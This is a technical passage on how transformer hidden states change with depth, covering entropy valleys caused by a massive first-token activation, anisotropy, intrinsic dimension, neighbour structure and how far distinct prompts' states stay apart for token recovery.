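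On Wikipedia text, the entropy in Pythia 410M dropped sharply in the middle layers and recovered later. BERT, in which every position attends to the whole text, kept a high entropy throughout. In Mamba, which isn't a transformer, entropy varied less with depth. Across Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the drop was greater in larger models, and it grew during training. Entropy also dropped in the middle layers of an image model that predicts patches in sequence, but not in those of four other vision models. Skean and colleagues concluded that left-to-right prediction leads a model to discard detail in its middle layers.

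One of their own measurements suggests that a massive activation could instead explain the compression. The outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers were only mildly compressed, and the marked compression appeared after the model had added them to the residual stream. A massive activation would produce this pattern because it is in the residual stream, while the sublayers receive normalised inputs.

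Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues made that connection explicit. They prove that the largest share $p_1$ is at least $M/(M+R)$, where $M$ is the squared norm of the first state and $R$ is the sum of the squared norms of all the others. The share is higher if the other states partly align with the first. For example, if the states at 20 positions are all perpendicular and of length 1, the entropy is 4.32 bits. Stretching the first state to length 14, the ratio in Llama 3.2 3B, gives it 91% of the total squared length (196 of 215) and lowers the entropy to 0.81 bits. The effective number of directions drops from 20 to 1.75, although the other 19 states haven't changed.

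The size of the effect depends on prompt length. With 1,024 positions and the same ratio of 14, the first state's share is only 16%. At a ratio of 100, it is 91% again. Valleys from prompts of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

The team tested the idea on six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 school maths problems. When the norm of the BOS state rose, entropy fell at the same layer, with an average correlation of −0.9 between the two changes. Attention sinks appeared at about the same depth, though the correlation was weaker, at 0.58. The BOS outlier, the entropy valley and the attention sinks all emerged around step 1,000 of training in Pythia 410M. In roughly the last 15% of the layers, entropy recovered and the ratio of the BOS norm to the other states' norms fell from over 1,000 to under 10, mainly because the other norms grew. In Gemma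 7B, the disparity arises because the other states' norms shrink, not because the BOS norm grows.

### Does the compression survive without the first position?

Neither team reports the direct test, which would be to delete the first row of the matrix and recompute the entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B, removing the first layer's MLP update at the BOS position only. The BOS norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The share of attention heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, where the outlier builds up in several steps, removing one step restored part of the entropy, and removing all of them eliminated the dip in entropy.

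So removing the outlier removes most of the valley. But it also removes the sinks, which changes what every later layer computes, so the intervention can't show how the other states are arranged in an unaltered model. The units are also unclear, because the text gives the entropy in bits while the charts label it as normalised, presumably as a fraction of the maximum. An entropy of 0.5 bits would mean 1.4 effective directions, which is still extreme compression, whereas half the maximum would mean 10 for a 100-token prompt.

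A second piece of evidence avoids mixing positions. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) sampled 262,144 sentences and took the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B at fixed positions, from the first token to the 1,024th. At a given position, entropy across sentences rose with depth. The paper estimated entropy with a trained autoencoder, so the numbers aren't comparable with the others, but if the middle layers generally lost information, entropy should have fallen there.

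This evidence suggests that one very long vector causes most of the valley, though the ordinary states may also be compressed more mildly. A prompt's entropy is a poor guide to token recovery because it depends on how the states at different positions in one text compare, while matching depends on the distances between candidate tokens at a single position. In the 20-position example, those distances at positions 2 to 20 are the same before and after the collapse.

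### What outliers do to distances

Suppose an observer wants to identify the first token of a text that has no BOS token. In Llama 2, every candidate produces outliers in the same coordinates. If two candidates' outliers have exactly the same values, they cancel when the observer subtracts one state from the other, and the distance depends only on the remaining coordinates. They don't cancel in cosine similarity, which they push close to 1. The relative gap is also misleading here, because the outliers increase the norm without bringing the candidates closer together.

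Rounding errors in an outlier coordinate don't always cancel when two states are compared, and they can make matching pick the wrong token. Between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 8 apart. Suppose the true token is a, and the original computation gives its outlier as 1,548.1, which rounds to 1,552. The observer's hardware adds the same terms in a different order, gets 1,547.9, and rounds to 1,544. The recomputed state for a is now 8 away from the observed state. Another candidate, b, has an outlier that also rounds to 1,552, and it differs from a by 0.1 in each of the other 4,095 coordinates. Its distance from the observed state is $0.1\sqrt{4095} \approx 6.4$, so matching picks b, even though a differs from the observed state in only one coordinate.

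A single outlier coordinate can contribute more rounding error than all the others together. Bfloat16 numbers are about 0.001 apart near 0.2 and 8 apart near 1,500. If the other coordinates are all near 0.2, their combined error typically has a length of 0.018. The error in an outlier near 1,500 is typically 2.3, more than 100 times larger. Above 2,048, the spacing doubles to 16.

The coarse spacing also affects later layers. If the model keeps the residual stream in bfloat16, a later update of 1.5 to a coordinate stored as 1,544 has no effect, because the sum rounds back to 1,544. If two computations differ by 8 in that coordinate, the difference can remain after a late layer subtracts the outlier and the coordinate returns to an ordinary size.

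Such errors are avoidable. An observer who knows the outlier coordinates can leave them out of the distance, which makes the distance to candidate a zero in this example. Higher precision throughout the computation also helps. Between 1,024 and 2,048, 16-bit floating-point numbers are 1 apart, while 32-bit ones are about 0.0001 apart. If the observer reproduces the original computation bit for bit, no value rounds differently. Leaving the coordinates out discards useful information when the outliers really differ between candidates. The standard deviation of 141 in Llama 2 7B suggests that some do, by far more than the rounding error, although that figure may also include differences between texts that are unrelated to the first token.

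Most later positions have no outlier, and ordinary rounding applies. The exceptions in Llama 2 7B are candidates such as the first full stop or newline in the text. Their outliers put them thousands of units away from the word candidates, which have none.

Direct measurements of this kind of noise in text models are scarce. Tai (2025), in *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, ran Evo, a model of DNA sequences, in bfloat16 with ten random seeds. At layer 11, the largest coordinates jumped, the effective number of dimensions fell and the variation between seeds rose sharply. This pattern is consistent with the rounding explanation, but the seeds may have changed more than the rounding, and the result may not apply to text models. Tai avoided the problem by using the states from layer 10.

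## How spread and neighbourhoods change with depth

Apart from the few positions with outliers, the hidden states at one layer form a cloud. The distances between these states matter for matching under noise, the second meaning of "invertible". What neighbouring states have in common affects reading tokens with a classifier, the fourth meaning. Most experiments on these properties measure averages over the whole cloud, but whether matching succeeds depends on the closest candidates.

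### Distances grow whatever the text

*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, compares pairs of prompts layer by layer, using meaningful texts, unrelated texts and strings of random tokens. Raw Euclidean distance generally grew with depth for all three types, which the paper attributes mostly to shared norm growth. Differences of meaning and topic became visible only with centred cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity after subtracting the average state.

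Suppose the average of a large collection of states at some layer is (10, 0), and two unrelated prompts produce (11, 1) and (11, −1). Subtracting the average leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The right-hand column shows a deeper layer where all states, including the average, are ten times as long.

| Quantity | Original states | States × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2 | 20 |
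| Euclidean distance after centring | 2 | 20 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cosine similarity after centring | 0 | 0 |

The raw cosine is high only because both states share the large component (10, 0). Another prompt, on the same topic as the first, has the state (12, 2). Its raw cosine with (11, 1) is 0.997, barely above the unrelated pair's 0.98. After centring, the cosine is 1 for the same-topic pair and 0 for the unrelated pair.

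The mean used for centring has to come from many more states than the two being compared. Centring two states on their own midpoint gives them a cosine of −1, whatever the prompts. For $n$ states that have equal lengths after centring, the average pairwise cosine is $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.11 for ten, so centring can make the states from a small set of prompts seem to point away from each other.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the states of each type of token in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 and measures how far these averages lie from the overall mean. The length of the overall mean grew from 35 to 379 over the layers of GPT-2, and from 25 to 424 in Gemma 2. The typical distance from the mean, divided by the mean's length, was about 0.8 in GPT-2's early and middle layers but only 0.3 at the last layer. In Gemma 2 this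 ratio started above 1.0 and settled at 0.6 to 0.7.

GPT-2's cloud of hidden states expanded about fourfold with depth, from a typical distance of 28 to 114, but shrank by about half relative to the length of the states. On average, therefore, noise of a fixed size becomes less of a problem with depth, while rounding error becomes more of one.

The same ratio predicts anisotropy. If every state differs from the mean by a fraction $q$ of the mean's length, in unrelated directions perpendicular to it, the average cosine similarity is

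$$b = \frac{1}{1+q^2}.$$

This is 0.61 when $q = 0.8$ and 0.92 when $q = 0.3$, so high similarity can come entirely from one shared vector. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found this at layer 6 of 12 in Pythia 160M, where centring reduced the average cosine between the centres of clusters of states from 0.362 to 0.002.

*Meaning Contracts* (2026) corrects for the mean and also removes the directions in which the states vary most. It compares Euclidean and cosine distance with a version of Mahalanobis distance that rescales the leading directions to equal variance. Removing directions may help in a study of meaning, but there is less reason to do it when recovering tokens, because two candidates may differ mainly in one of the removed directions.

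### Anisotropy since 2019

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports the best-known early measurement. It compared the states of words that appear in at least five different contexts in a collection of sentences, using the 12-layer GPT-2 and two other models. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. Ethayarajh described the states as occupying a narrow cone.

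The 0.6 is close to the 0.61 that follows from GPT-2's mean and spread, so the cone is probably little more than the shared mean. The end of the curve is less certain because his last state may include GPT-2's final LayerNorm, although that can't have caused a rise that starts at layer 8.

Later models don't all become more anisotropic towards the output. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured five model families and found an average cosine similarity above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model. In BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, it rose quickly, stayed high for many layers and fell sharply in the final two, except that the smallest BLOOM model peaked at 0.86 without a plateau. OPT and Qwen3 reached at least 0.99 in some layers. For Llama models, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports a sudden jump in average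 cosine similarity at the second layer, followed by a decrease.

Having every last-layer state point the same way doesn't seem to be an advantage either. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) measures the average pairwise cosine distance between hidden states, mostly at the final layer, and finds that models with more widely spread states predict text better. The paper's later conference version reports this for Llama, Qwen and other model families, on encyclopaedia articles, news and scientific abstracts. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that spreading out a given model's states would improve it.

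Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, report a plateau and a late drop for a different property, how closely distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Their score is 0 for a perfect tree. For Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, they report median scores of about 0.995 in the middle layers and 0.55 to 0.68 at the last layer. These numbers can't be right under their printed formula, because the triangle inequality limits the score to at most 0.5 for any kind of distance. A massive activation at the first position should also push the middle layers' scores towards 0, because one very distant point makes the other distances negligible by comparison. Until someone resolves these problems, the study is weak support for any claim about depth.

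### States of the same word drift apart

Ethayarajh's other result matters more for reading tokens without their context. He measured self-similarity, the average cosine between states of the same word in different sentences, and subtracted the average cosine between random words at that layer. The adjusted score fell with depth in all three models. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest scores despite having few meanings, so variety of context seems to matter more than ambiguity. The score was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer, and he concluded that the states there were almost maximally specific to their context.

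The subtraction exaggerates that last step. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so if random words already have a similarity of $b$, the adjusted score can be at most $1-b$. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, it equals

$$c\,(1-b),$$

where $c$ is the cosine between two states of the word after centring. Take a word whose centred states agree closely, with $c = 0.9$. At $b = 0.6$ it scores 0.36. At $b = 0.99$ it scores 0.009, although its states agree exactly as well as before. The collapse in GPT-2's last layers may therefore reflect the rising similarity of all words. The decline between layers 2 and 8, where $b$ was nearly flat, doesn't have this problem.

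He also measured how much of a word's variation across contexts a single direction could explain. After a similar adjustment, the average was under 5% at every layer of every model. In GPT-2, the unadjusted figure was around 30% for layers 2 to 11, so the conclusion for that model again depends on the subtraction.

The claim that a word's hidden states spread out with depth still seems right as a general tendency. This spread makes a token harder to identify using one fixed reference point per word, but it does not hinder matching.

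### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

A set of hidden states with 4,096 coordinates may vary in far fewer independent ways, and the number of these ways is its intrinsic dimension. Unlike the effective dimension, which is calculated from variances along straight axes, the intrinsic dimension can describe a curved surface. For example, a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even when it is rolled up.

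*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly around a given point in $d$ dimensions, the number within radius $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within that radius, so the probability that the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ exceeds $x$ is $x^{-d}$. On a line, half of all points have a ratio above 2. In ten dimensions, half have a ratio above just 1.07, because most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface.

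Fitting $d$ to the observed ratios by maximum likelihood gives

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}.$$

For three points with ratios of 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20, the estimate is 9.2, though real studies use thousands of points. Noise affects the smallest distances most, which tends to make the estimate too high. Researchers therefore repeat the estimate at larger scales, by discarding some of the points or comparing more distant neighbours, and look for a range of scales where it stays stable.

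Centring does not change this estimate, because it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. Multiplying every state by the same number does not change it either, because the ratios between distances stay the same. Shared norm growth therefore does not affect intrinsic dimension, but for the same reason intrinsic dimension does not measure the size of the gap.

### Where the dimension rises and falls

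Valeriani and colleagues worked mainly with models of protein sequences and images. In the protein models, the intrinsic dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch, and rose again at the end. Their evidence on text was preliminary. In Llama 2 70B, run on sentences from film reviews, the intrinsic dimension had three peaks.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in five language models with 32 layers each: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and OPT 6.7B. It used 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, and took the hidden state of the last token at every layer. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10. In four of the models it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and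 had mostly fallen by layer 20, while in OPT the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, smaller than the first except in OLMo.

The peak in dimension depends on coherent text. When the team shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, the dimension stayed low at every layer. But in *Metric Choice*, distances between strings of random tokens grew along with the rest. States can evidently move farther apart without gaining dimensions, so growing distances alone aren't a sign that the model is processing the text's meaning.

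Cheng and colleagues found this rise by comparing only the last positions of thousands of different prompts. It therefore doesn't contradict the entropy valley in the middle layers, which comes mostly from the first position.

Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, next-token prediction tended to be better when the peak started earlier (the rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and prediction error was 0.65). This evidence is weak because the 15 points come from only five models, but it is consistent with Cheng and Antonello (2024), *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, who found that the first phase came to occupy fewer layers as training continued. They also found that a layer's intrinsic dimension corresponds closely to how well its states predict human brain responses to language.

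### How many neighbours two layers share

Neighbour overlap measures how far one layer rearranges the cloud. For each text, take its $k$ nearest neighbours at layer $l$ and again at layer $m$, count those that appear in both lists, and divide by $k$. The overlap is the average over all $N$ texts:

$$\chi_k^{l,m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lvert \mathcal N_k^l(i)\cap \mathcal N_k^m(i)\rvert}{k},$$

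where $\mathcal N_k^l(i)$ is the list for text $i$ at layer $l$. If a text's three nearest neighbours are a, b and c at one layer and a, c and d at the next, its share is 2/3. Replacing the second list with all texts that have the same label, such as "positive review", turns the formula into a test of whether neighbours agree on that label.

In the protein models, consecutive layers shared only about half their neighbours during the early dimension peak. In the long stretch of layers after the peak, the larger models kept over 90% of neighbours from one layer to the next. The neighbours changed again in the last layers.

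Cheng and colleagues tried this measure on language and got no interpretable results, so they used information imbalance instead. This statistic is based on how each text's nearest neighbour at one layer ranks among its neighbours at another. A value near 0 means that nearest neighbours stay close, and a value near 1 means their ranks are no better than random. With 10,000 texts, a value of 0.1 corresponds to an average rank of 500.

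By this measure, nearest neighbours at the dimension peak tended to be far apart at the first layer. The peak layers also predicted neighbours in fewer later layers than other layers did. These results show that the information in the initial representation no longer determines which states are close at the peak. Cheng and colleagues infer that the peak layers no longer contain that information, which is too strong if "contain" has its ordinary sense, because the states at an injective layer still determine every token.

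### What neighbours have in common

At the embedding layer, how close two hidden states are depends almost entirely on their tokens. In Llama, for example, all texts that end in the same token have the same state at the last position. The first few layers keep much of this arrangement. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) matched each hidden state to the input token with the closest embedding. From layer 8 onwards in the model it examined, the states were harder to identify and could no longer be interpreted in terms of the embedding.

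*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) converted early hidden states of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B into next-token predictions. The top predictions came overwhelmingly from the ten most frequent tokens, and later layers revised them heavily. Early states therefore can't yet be grouped by a precise prediction of the next token.

Hidden states in the middle layers reflect context and meaning more strongly. Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the states of each layer. As the dimension rose, the classifiers became less accurate at identifying a sentence's length or whether it contained a particular word. Their accuracy on grammatical and semantic tests, such as detecting two swapped words or one word that doesn't fit, reached or approached its maximum within the dimension peak and mostly stayed at that level. Skean and colleagues likewise found that intermediate layers provided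 better features than the last layer on 32 text-embedding tasks.

But a classifier can use information that has little influence on distances. Valeriani and colleagues tested neighbours directly. In Llama 2 70B, neighbouring reviews most often shared a sentiment, positive or negative, at about 30% of the depth. This was the first minimum in dimension after the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues place the semantic change within the peak itself. The methods differ enough to account for this, because a trained classifier can work with only one usable direction, while neighbours reliably share a label only once it dominates the distances, which may take several more layers. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Valeriani and colleagues also averaged the states over all positions in their main experiments.

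*TokDrift* (2025) compared hidden states before and after rewriting program code in ways that change how it splits into tokens. The states were most similar in the middle layers in most cases, and less similar at the last layer. But the comparison used raw cosine similarity, and in many models unrelated states are also most similar in the middle layers. The result therefore can't distinguish shared meaning from anisotropy without centring the states or using unrelated pairs as a baseline.

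The layer where meaning is clearest also varies. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared hidden-state distances among 5,000 nouns with eight models' responses in word-association tasks. In the task that agreed better with the hidden states, agreement peaked in early to middle layers when the prompt drew attention to a word's meaning, and later when the researchers averaged a word's states over many natural contexts. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), which covers 11 models and six scientific fields, says it is still uncertain whether any account of how information is distributed across layers holds for all models.

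States increasingly group by the token they predict as they approach the output. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted and swapped layers in eight models. They propose that the second half of a model begins with a transition in which states align more with the output vocabulary. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the distance between two states with the difference between the predictions they lead to. For two occurrences of the same token, both Euclidean distance and angle tracked that difference increasingly well with depth. For different tokens, only angle came to track it in the later layers, because Euclidean distance also depends on the states' norms, which vary in ways that have little to do with the prediction. A neighbour list based on Euclidean distance can therefore miss late grouping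 that one based on angle would reveal.

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) described the same change in terms of information. In left-to-right models, information about the past faded in the upper layers while predictions formed. Models trained to fill in masked words instead partly lost the token's identity and then rebuilt it at the top, since they also had to output it. Cheng and colleagues found a superficially similar pattern in left-to-right models. The presence of particular words became easier to detect again after the dimension peak, probably because the model was preparing its next word. This returning word information may therefore point to the wrong token when someone tries to read the current token from a late state.

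## How far apart different prompts stay at each layer

Averages over many hidden states don't show how close the closest two are. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that two different prompts almost never share a hidden state, which concerns the first meaning of "invertible". They also measure the smallest distances they find between different prompts' hidden states at each layer, which matter for the second meaning, matching under noise. Those distances grow with depth in every model they report. But much of the growth comes from context entering the state, so it is a poor guide to how well a deep layer separates candidates for the current token.

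### The injectivity theorem

Under the theorem's conditions, with probability one, no two prompts within the model's maximum length have the same last-token hidden state after the last layer. The theorem applies to left-to-right transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length, at least four coordinates per state and at least one attention head per layer. Every component must be real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. The initial parameters must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

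Polynomials and exponentials are analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions, and quotients whose denominator is never zero. This covers attention, LayerNorm (because a small constant keeps its denominator above zero) and the usual MLP activation functions, SiLU and GELU. All 18 models on the team's list, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, use analytic activations. Meta's OPT uses ReLU, which isn't analytic because it has a kink at zero.

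The proof uses the squared distance $h(\theta)$ between two prompts' last-token states, as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve in a plane. Parameters drawn at random from a density miss such a set with probability one. It is therefore enough to find one parameter setting at which the two states differ.

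If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, the team sets every layer to do nothing, so the last state is a token vector plus a position vector, and chooses those vectors to make the states differ. If the prompts have the same length and last token, the team sets one attention head in the first layer to attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy information that depends on the token there. Each pair of prompts therefore has the same last state only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero. The construction needs only one working layer, so the same argument applies to the state after any layer from 1 onwards.

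For prompts of different lengths, the construction relies on learned position vectors like GPT-2's. Llama and Gemma instead rotate the queries and keys inside attention, which changes the attention weights but not the vectors that attention averages. If such a model reads one token repeated, without a BOS token, every position averages identical vectors, and the result doesn't depend on how many there are. Two copies and three copies of the token therefore have the same final-position hidden state at every layer, whatever the parameters. A BOS token generally removes this collision. The collision never arises in matching, because all candidates are at the same position.

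### Why training preserves the result

Training could in principle move a randomly initialized model onto the collision set. For example, with one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\theta^2/2$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ takes $\theta$ to $(1-\eta)\theta$. At $\eta = 1$, one step takes every starting value to 0, so if 0 were a collision point, training would always reach it. At $\eta = 0.5$, each step halves $\theta$, so it is never exactly 0 unless it starts there.

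For a transformer, the step is $\phi(\theta) = \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, and what matters is the determinant of its derivative. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the step is locally reversible, so it can't squash a region of positive volume into a thin set. The determinant is itself analytic, so again a single non-zero value is enough. When all parameters are zero, it equals

$$(1-\eta^2\lVert w\rVert^2)^d,$$

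where $w$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary minus the target distribution. Both $\eta$ and $\lVert w\rVert$ are below 1, so this is positive. A parameter distribution with a density therefore still has one after any finite number of steps, including steps on small batches of data.

Developers usually train large models with Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each step using running averages of past gradients. Adam has no obvious tendency to produce collisions, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. The proof is for a simpler procedure than the one used to train most of the tested models.

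### No minimum distance, and no rounding

The theorem gives no lower bound on distance. Suppose the distance between two prompts' states were $|\theta|$, with $\theta$ uniform between −1 and 1. The distance would be zero with probability zero, but it would have a one-in-a-million chance of being below 0.000001. If 5 billion pairs had these odds, about 5,000 of them would be that close, and the theorem would still hold.

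*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain pairs of distinct inputs can have arbitrarily close last-token states in the final layer, and that low-precision number formats make this worse. Averaging could produce such pairs. If an attention head in the first layer averages equally over $n$ positions, changing one earlier token changes the head's output by an amount proportional to $1/n$. This result is compatible with distinct inputs having distinct states, because states can be arbitrarily close without being equal.

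A more basic problem is that transformers operate on a finite number of bits, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*. The parameter settings a computer can store form a finite set, which has measure zero, so strictly speaking the theorem guarantees nothing about any stored model.

Some long prompts must share a last-token state, because there are more possible prompts than possible states. A state in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, so a 16-bit format allows at most $2^{12{,}288}$ different states. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes about $2^{15{,}992}$ prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the same format makes shared states unavoidable among prompts of about 3,900 tokens, far fewer than the 128,000 it accepts. This limit doesn't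 apply to an observer who has the states at all positions, because they only need to identify one token from each state.

### The search for collisions

To look for collisions in trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections (C4 and the Pile) and Python code on GitHub. They recorded the last token's state and compared all pairs, about 5 billion of them. They set the collision threshold at a distance of 0.000001 and found no collision in any model at any layer. The smallest distances were:

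| Model | Layers | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 32 | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Phi-4, 4-bit weights | 40 | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit weights | 80 | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The team published charts for three GPT-2 models and for Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B and 12B parameters (26, 34 and 48 layers). The smallest distances between prompts were far above the threshold at every layer, and the distances tended to rise with depth. In Gemma 3 they also rose with model size. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of coordinates. If two states differ by the same amount in every coordinate, their distance grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, so going from the 1B model's 1,152 coordinates to the 12B model's 3,840 would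 by itself multiply the distance by about 1.8.

Prompt length mattered little beyond the first few tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the minimum distance rose quickly for short prompts, then stayed roughly level up to about 500 tokens. Gemma 3 1B behaved similarly. These were ordinary prompts, though, so the result doesn't rule out the especially close pairs that Barbero and colleagues describe.

### Why a fixed threshold shows little

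Absolute distances between hidden states depend on a scale that can change without affecting a model's predictions. If we multiplied a pre-norm model's embedding table and the output of every sublayer by one millionth, and left the output weights alone, the predictions would stay the same because each sublayer normalises its input (provided the small constant in the normalisation shrank accordingly). But Llama 3.1 8B's minimum distance at the last layer would drop from 0.620 to 0.00000062, which is below the collision threshold.

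The threshold is also far smaller than a bfloat16 rounding step. In the late layers of GPT-2 XL, that step is 1/32 in a typical coordinate, about 30,000 times the threshold, so two states that differed by one step in a single coordinate would count as distinct. The appendix gives another criterion, under which two states collide if every coordinate agrees to within about 0.001% of its size. This accounts for scale, but neighboring bfloat16 numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, hundreds of times that tolerance, so this criterion, like the first, comes close to testing for exact equality.

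Rounding a state to bfloat16 typically moves it by about 0.15% of its norm. The two closest prompts in Llama 3.1 8B are only 0.001 apart at the first layer, so rounding is enough to hide the difference if the norm there is above roughly 0.7. A norm that large seems likely, since the special first token of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B has a norm of 1.13 even before the first layer. The two prompts may therefore be distinct at that layer in 32-bit arithmetic but practically indistinguishable in bfloat16, the format most people use.

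### Same last token, different context

The minimum distances at layer 1 are so small partly because many prompts end in the same token. This is unavoidable in Mistral 7B because there are 100,000 prompts and only 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Two prompts with the same last token start from the same embedding, and only attention can separate them. If they are still very close after layer 1, that layer has brought in little of the context.

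Further tests by Nikolaou and colleagues make it possible to separate this effect from differences between tokens. In one, they took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so every prompt had the same last token and the same expected next word. In two others, they wrote a few solved examples, either French translations or additions, with different separators such as a colon or an arrow. Those prompts ended in the separator, so the last tokens differed while the correct answer stayed the same. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

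| Prompts compared | Last token | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 mixed texts | Same or different | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 | About 620× |
| Different openings, same ending | Same | 0.046 | 0.733 | 6.227 | 135× |
| Translations, different separators | Different | 0.694 | 1.632 | 4.202 | 6× |
| Additions, different separators | Different | 0.789 | 2.126 | 8.245 | 10× |

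(The 620 is very rough. A first-layer value that rounds to 0.001 could mean anything from about 410 to 1,240.)

When two prompts end in the same token, the distance between their final-token states starts near zero and grows more than a hundredfold as attention brings in the context. When the last tokens differ, the states are already well apart after one layer, and the distance then grows about as much as norm growth alone would produce. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found that the mean norm in a Llama model grew 8.8-fold between an early and a late layer. Mistral 7B and Phi-4-mini show the same contrast: the distance grew 291 and 217 times for the shared ending, but 4 to 20 times for the separators. The comparison with norm growth is approximate because norms were not measured on these exact prompts, but the difference between the two kinds of test is too large for that to matter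 much.

Deeper layers separate prompts better if the prompts differ in their earlier text. This helps an observer who has only the last state and wants to recover the whole prompt, but it is much less relevant to someone who already knows the prefix and wants the current token.

The minimum distance also depends on which prompts are in the random collection. The team found that the closest last-layer pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were nearly identical pieces of Python code, which typically differed only in newlines at the end. A collection without such near-duplicates could well have a larger minimum, and adding prompts can never raise it.

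### The gap after one prefix

The relevant distance for matching is the gap, and the guarantee by Nikolaou and colleagues requires noise below half the gap at every position. For example, a text whose gaps are 2, 3 and 0.4 can be recovered despite any noise below 0.2. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm, SIPIT, accepts a candidate if its state lies within a tolerance of the observed one. The tolerance must be at least as large as the noise and smaller than half the gap. Because the observer doesn't know the gap in advance, they suggest either starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no candidate fits, or setting it using states from known texts.

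One experiment measured something close to the gap in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. Each of 1,000 tokens was appended to each of 100 prompts, and the smallest distance between the resulting hidden states for each prompt was averaged over the prompts. This average rose at every layer, from 1.85 after layer 1 to 3.92 after layer 11 and 4.64 after layer 12.

The norm grew faster. GPT-2 Small's hidden states have 768 coordinates, so the rise in their standard deviation from about 2 to nearly 16 corresponds to a rise in the norm from roughly 55 to 440.

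| Quantity | After layer 1 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance among 1,000 candidates | 1.85 | 4.64 |
| Approximate norm | 55 | 440 |
| Smallest distance relative to norm | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The last layer is 2.5 times as robust as the first to noise of a fixed size, but only about a third as robust to noise that grows with the states, such as rounding error. The last layer's figure is uncertain because the last state in Hugging Face's list may already include the final LayerNorm. But the distance between prompts grew by about 8% per layer up to layer 11, while the norm grew by an average of 21% per layer over the whole model, so the conclusion probably doesn't depend on the last layer.

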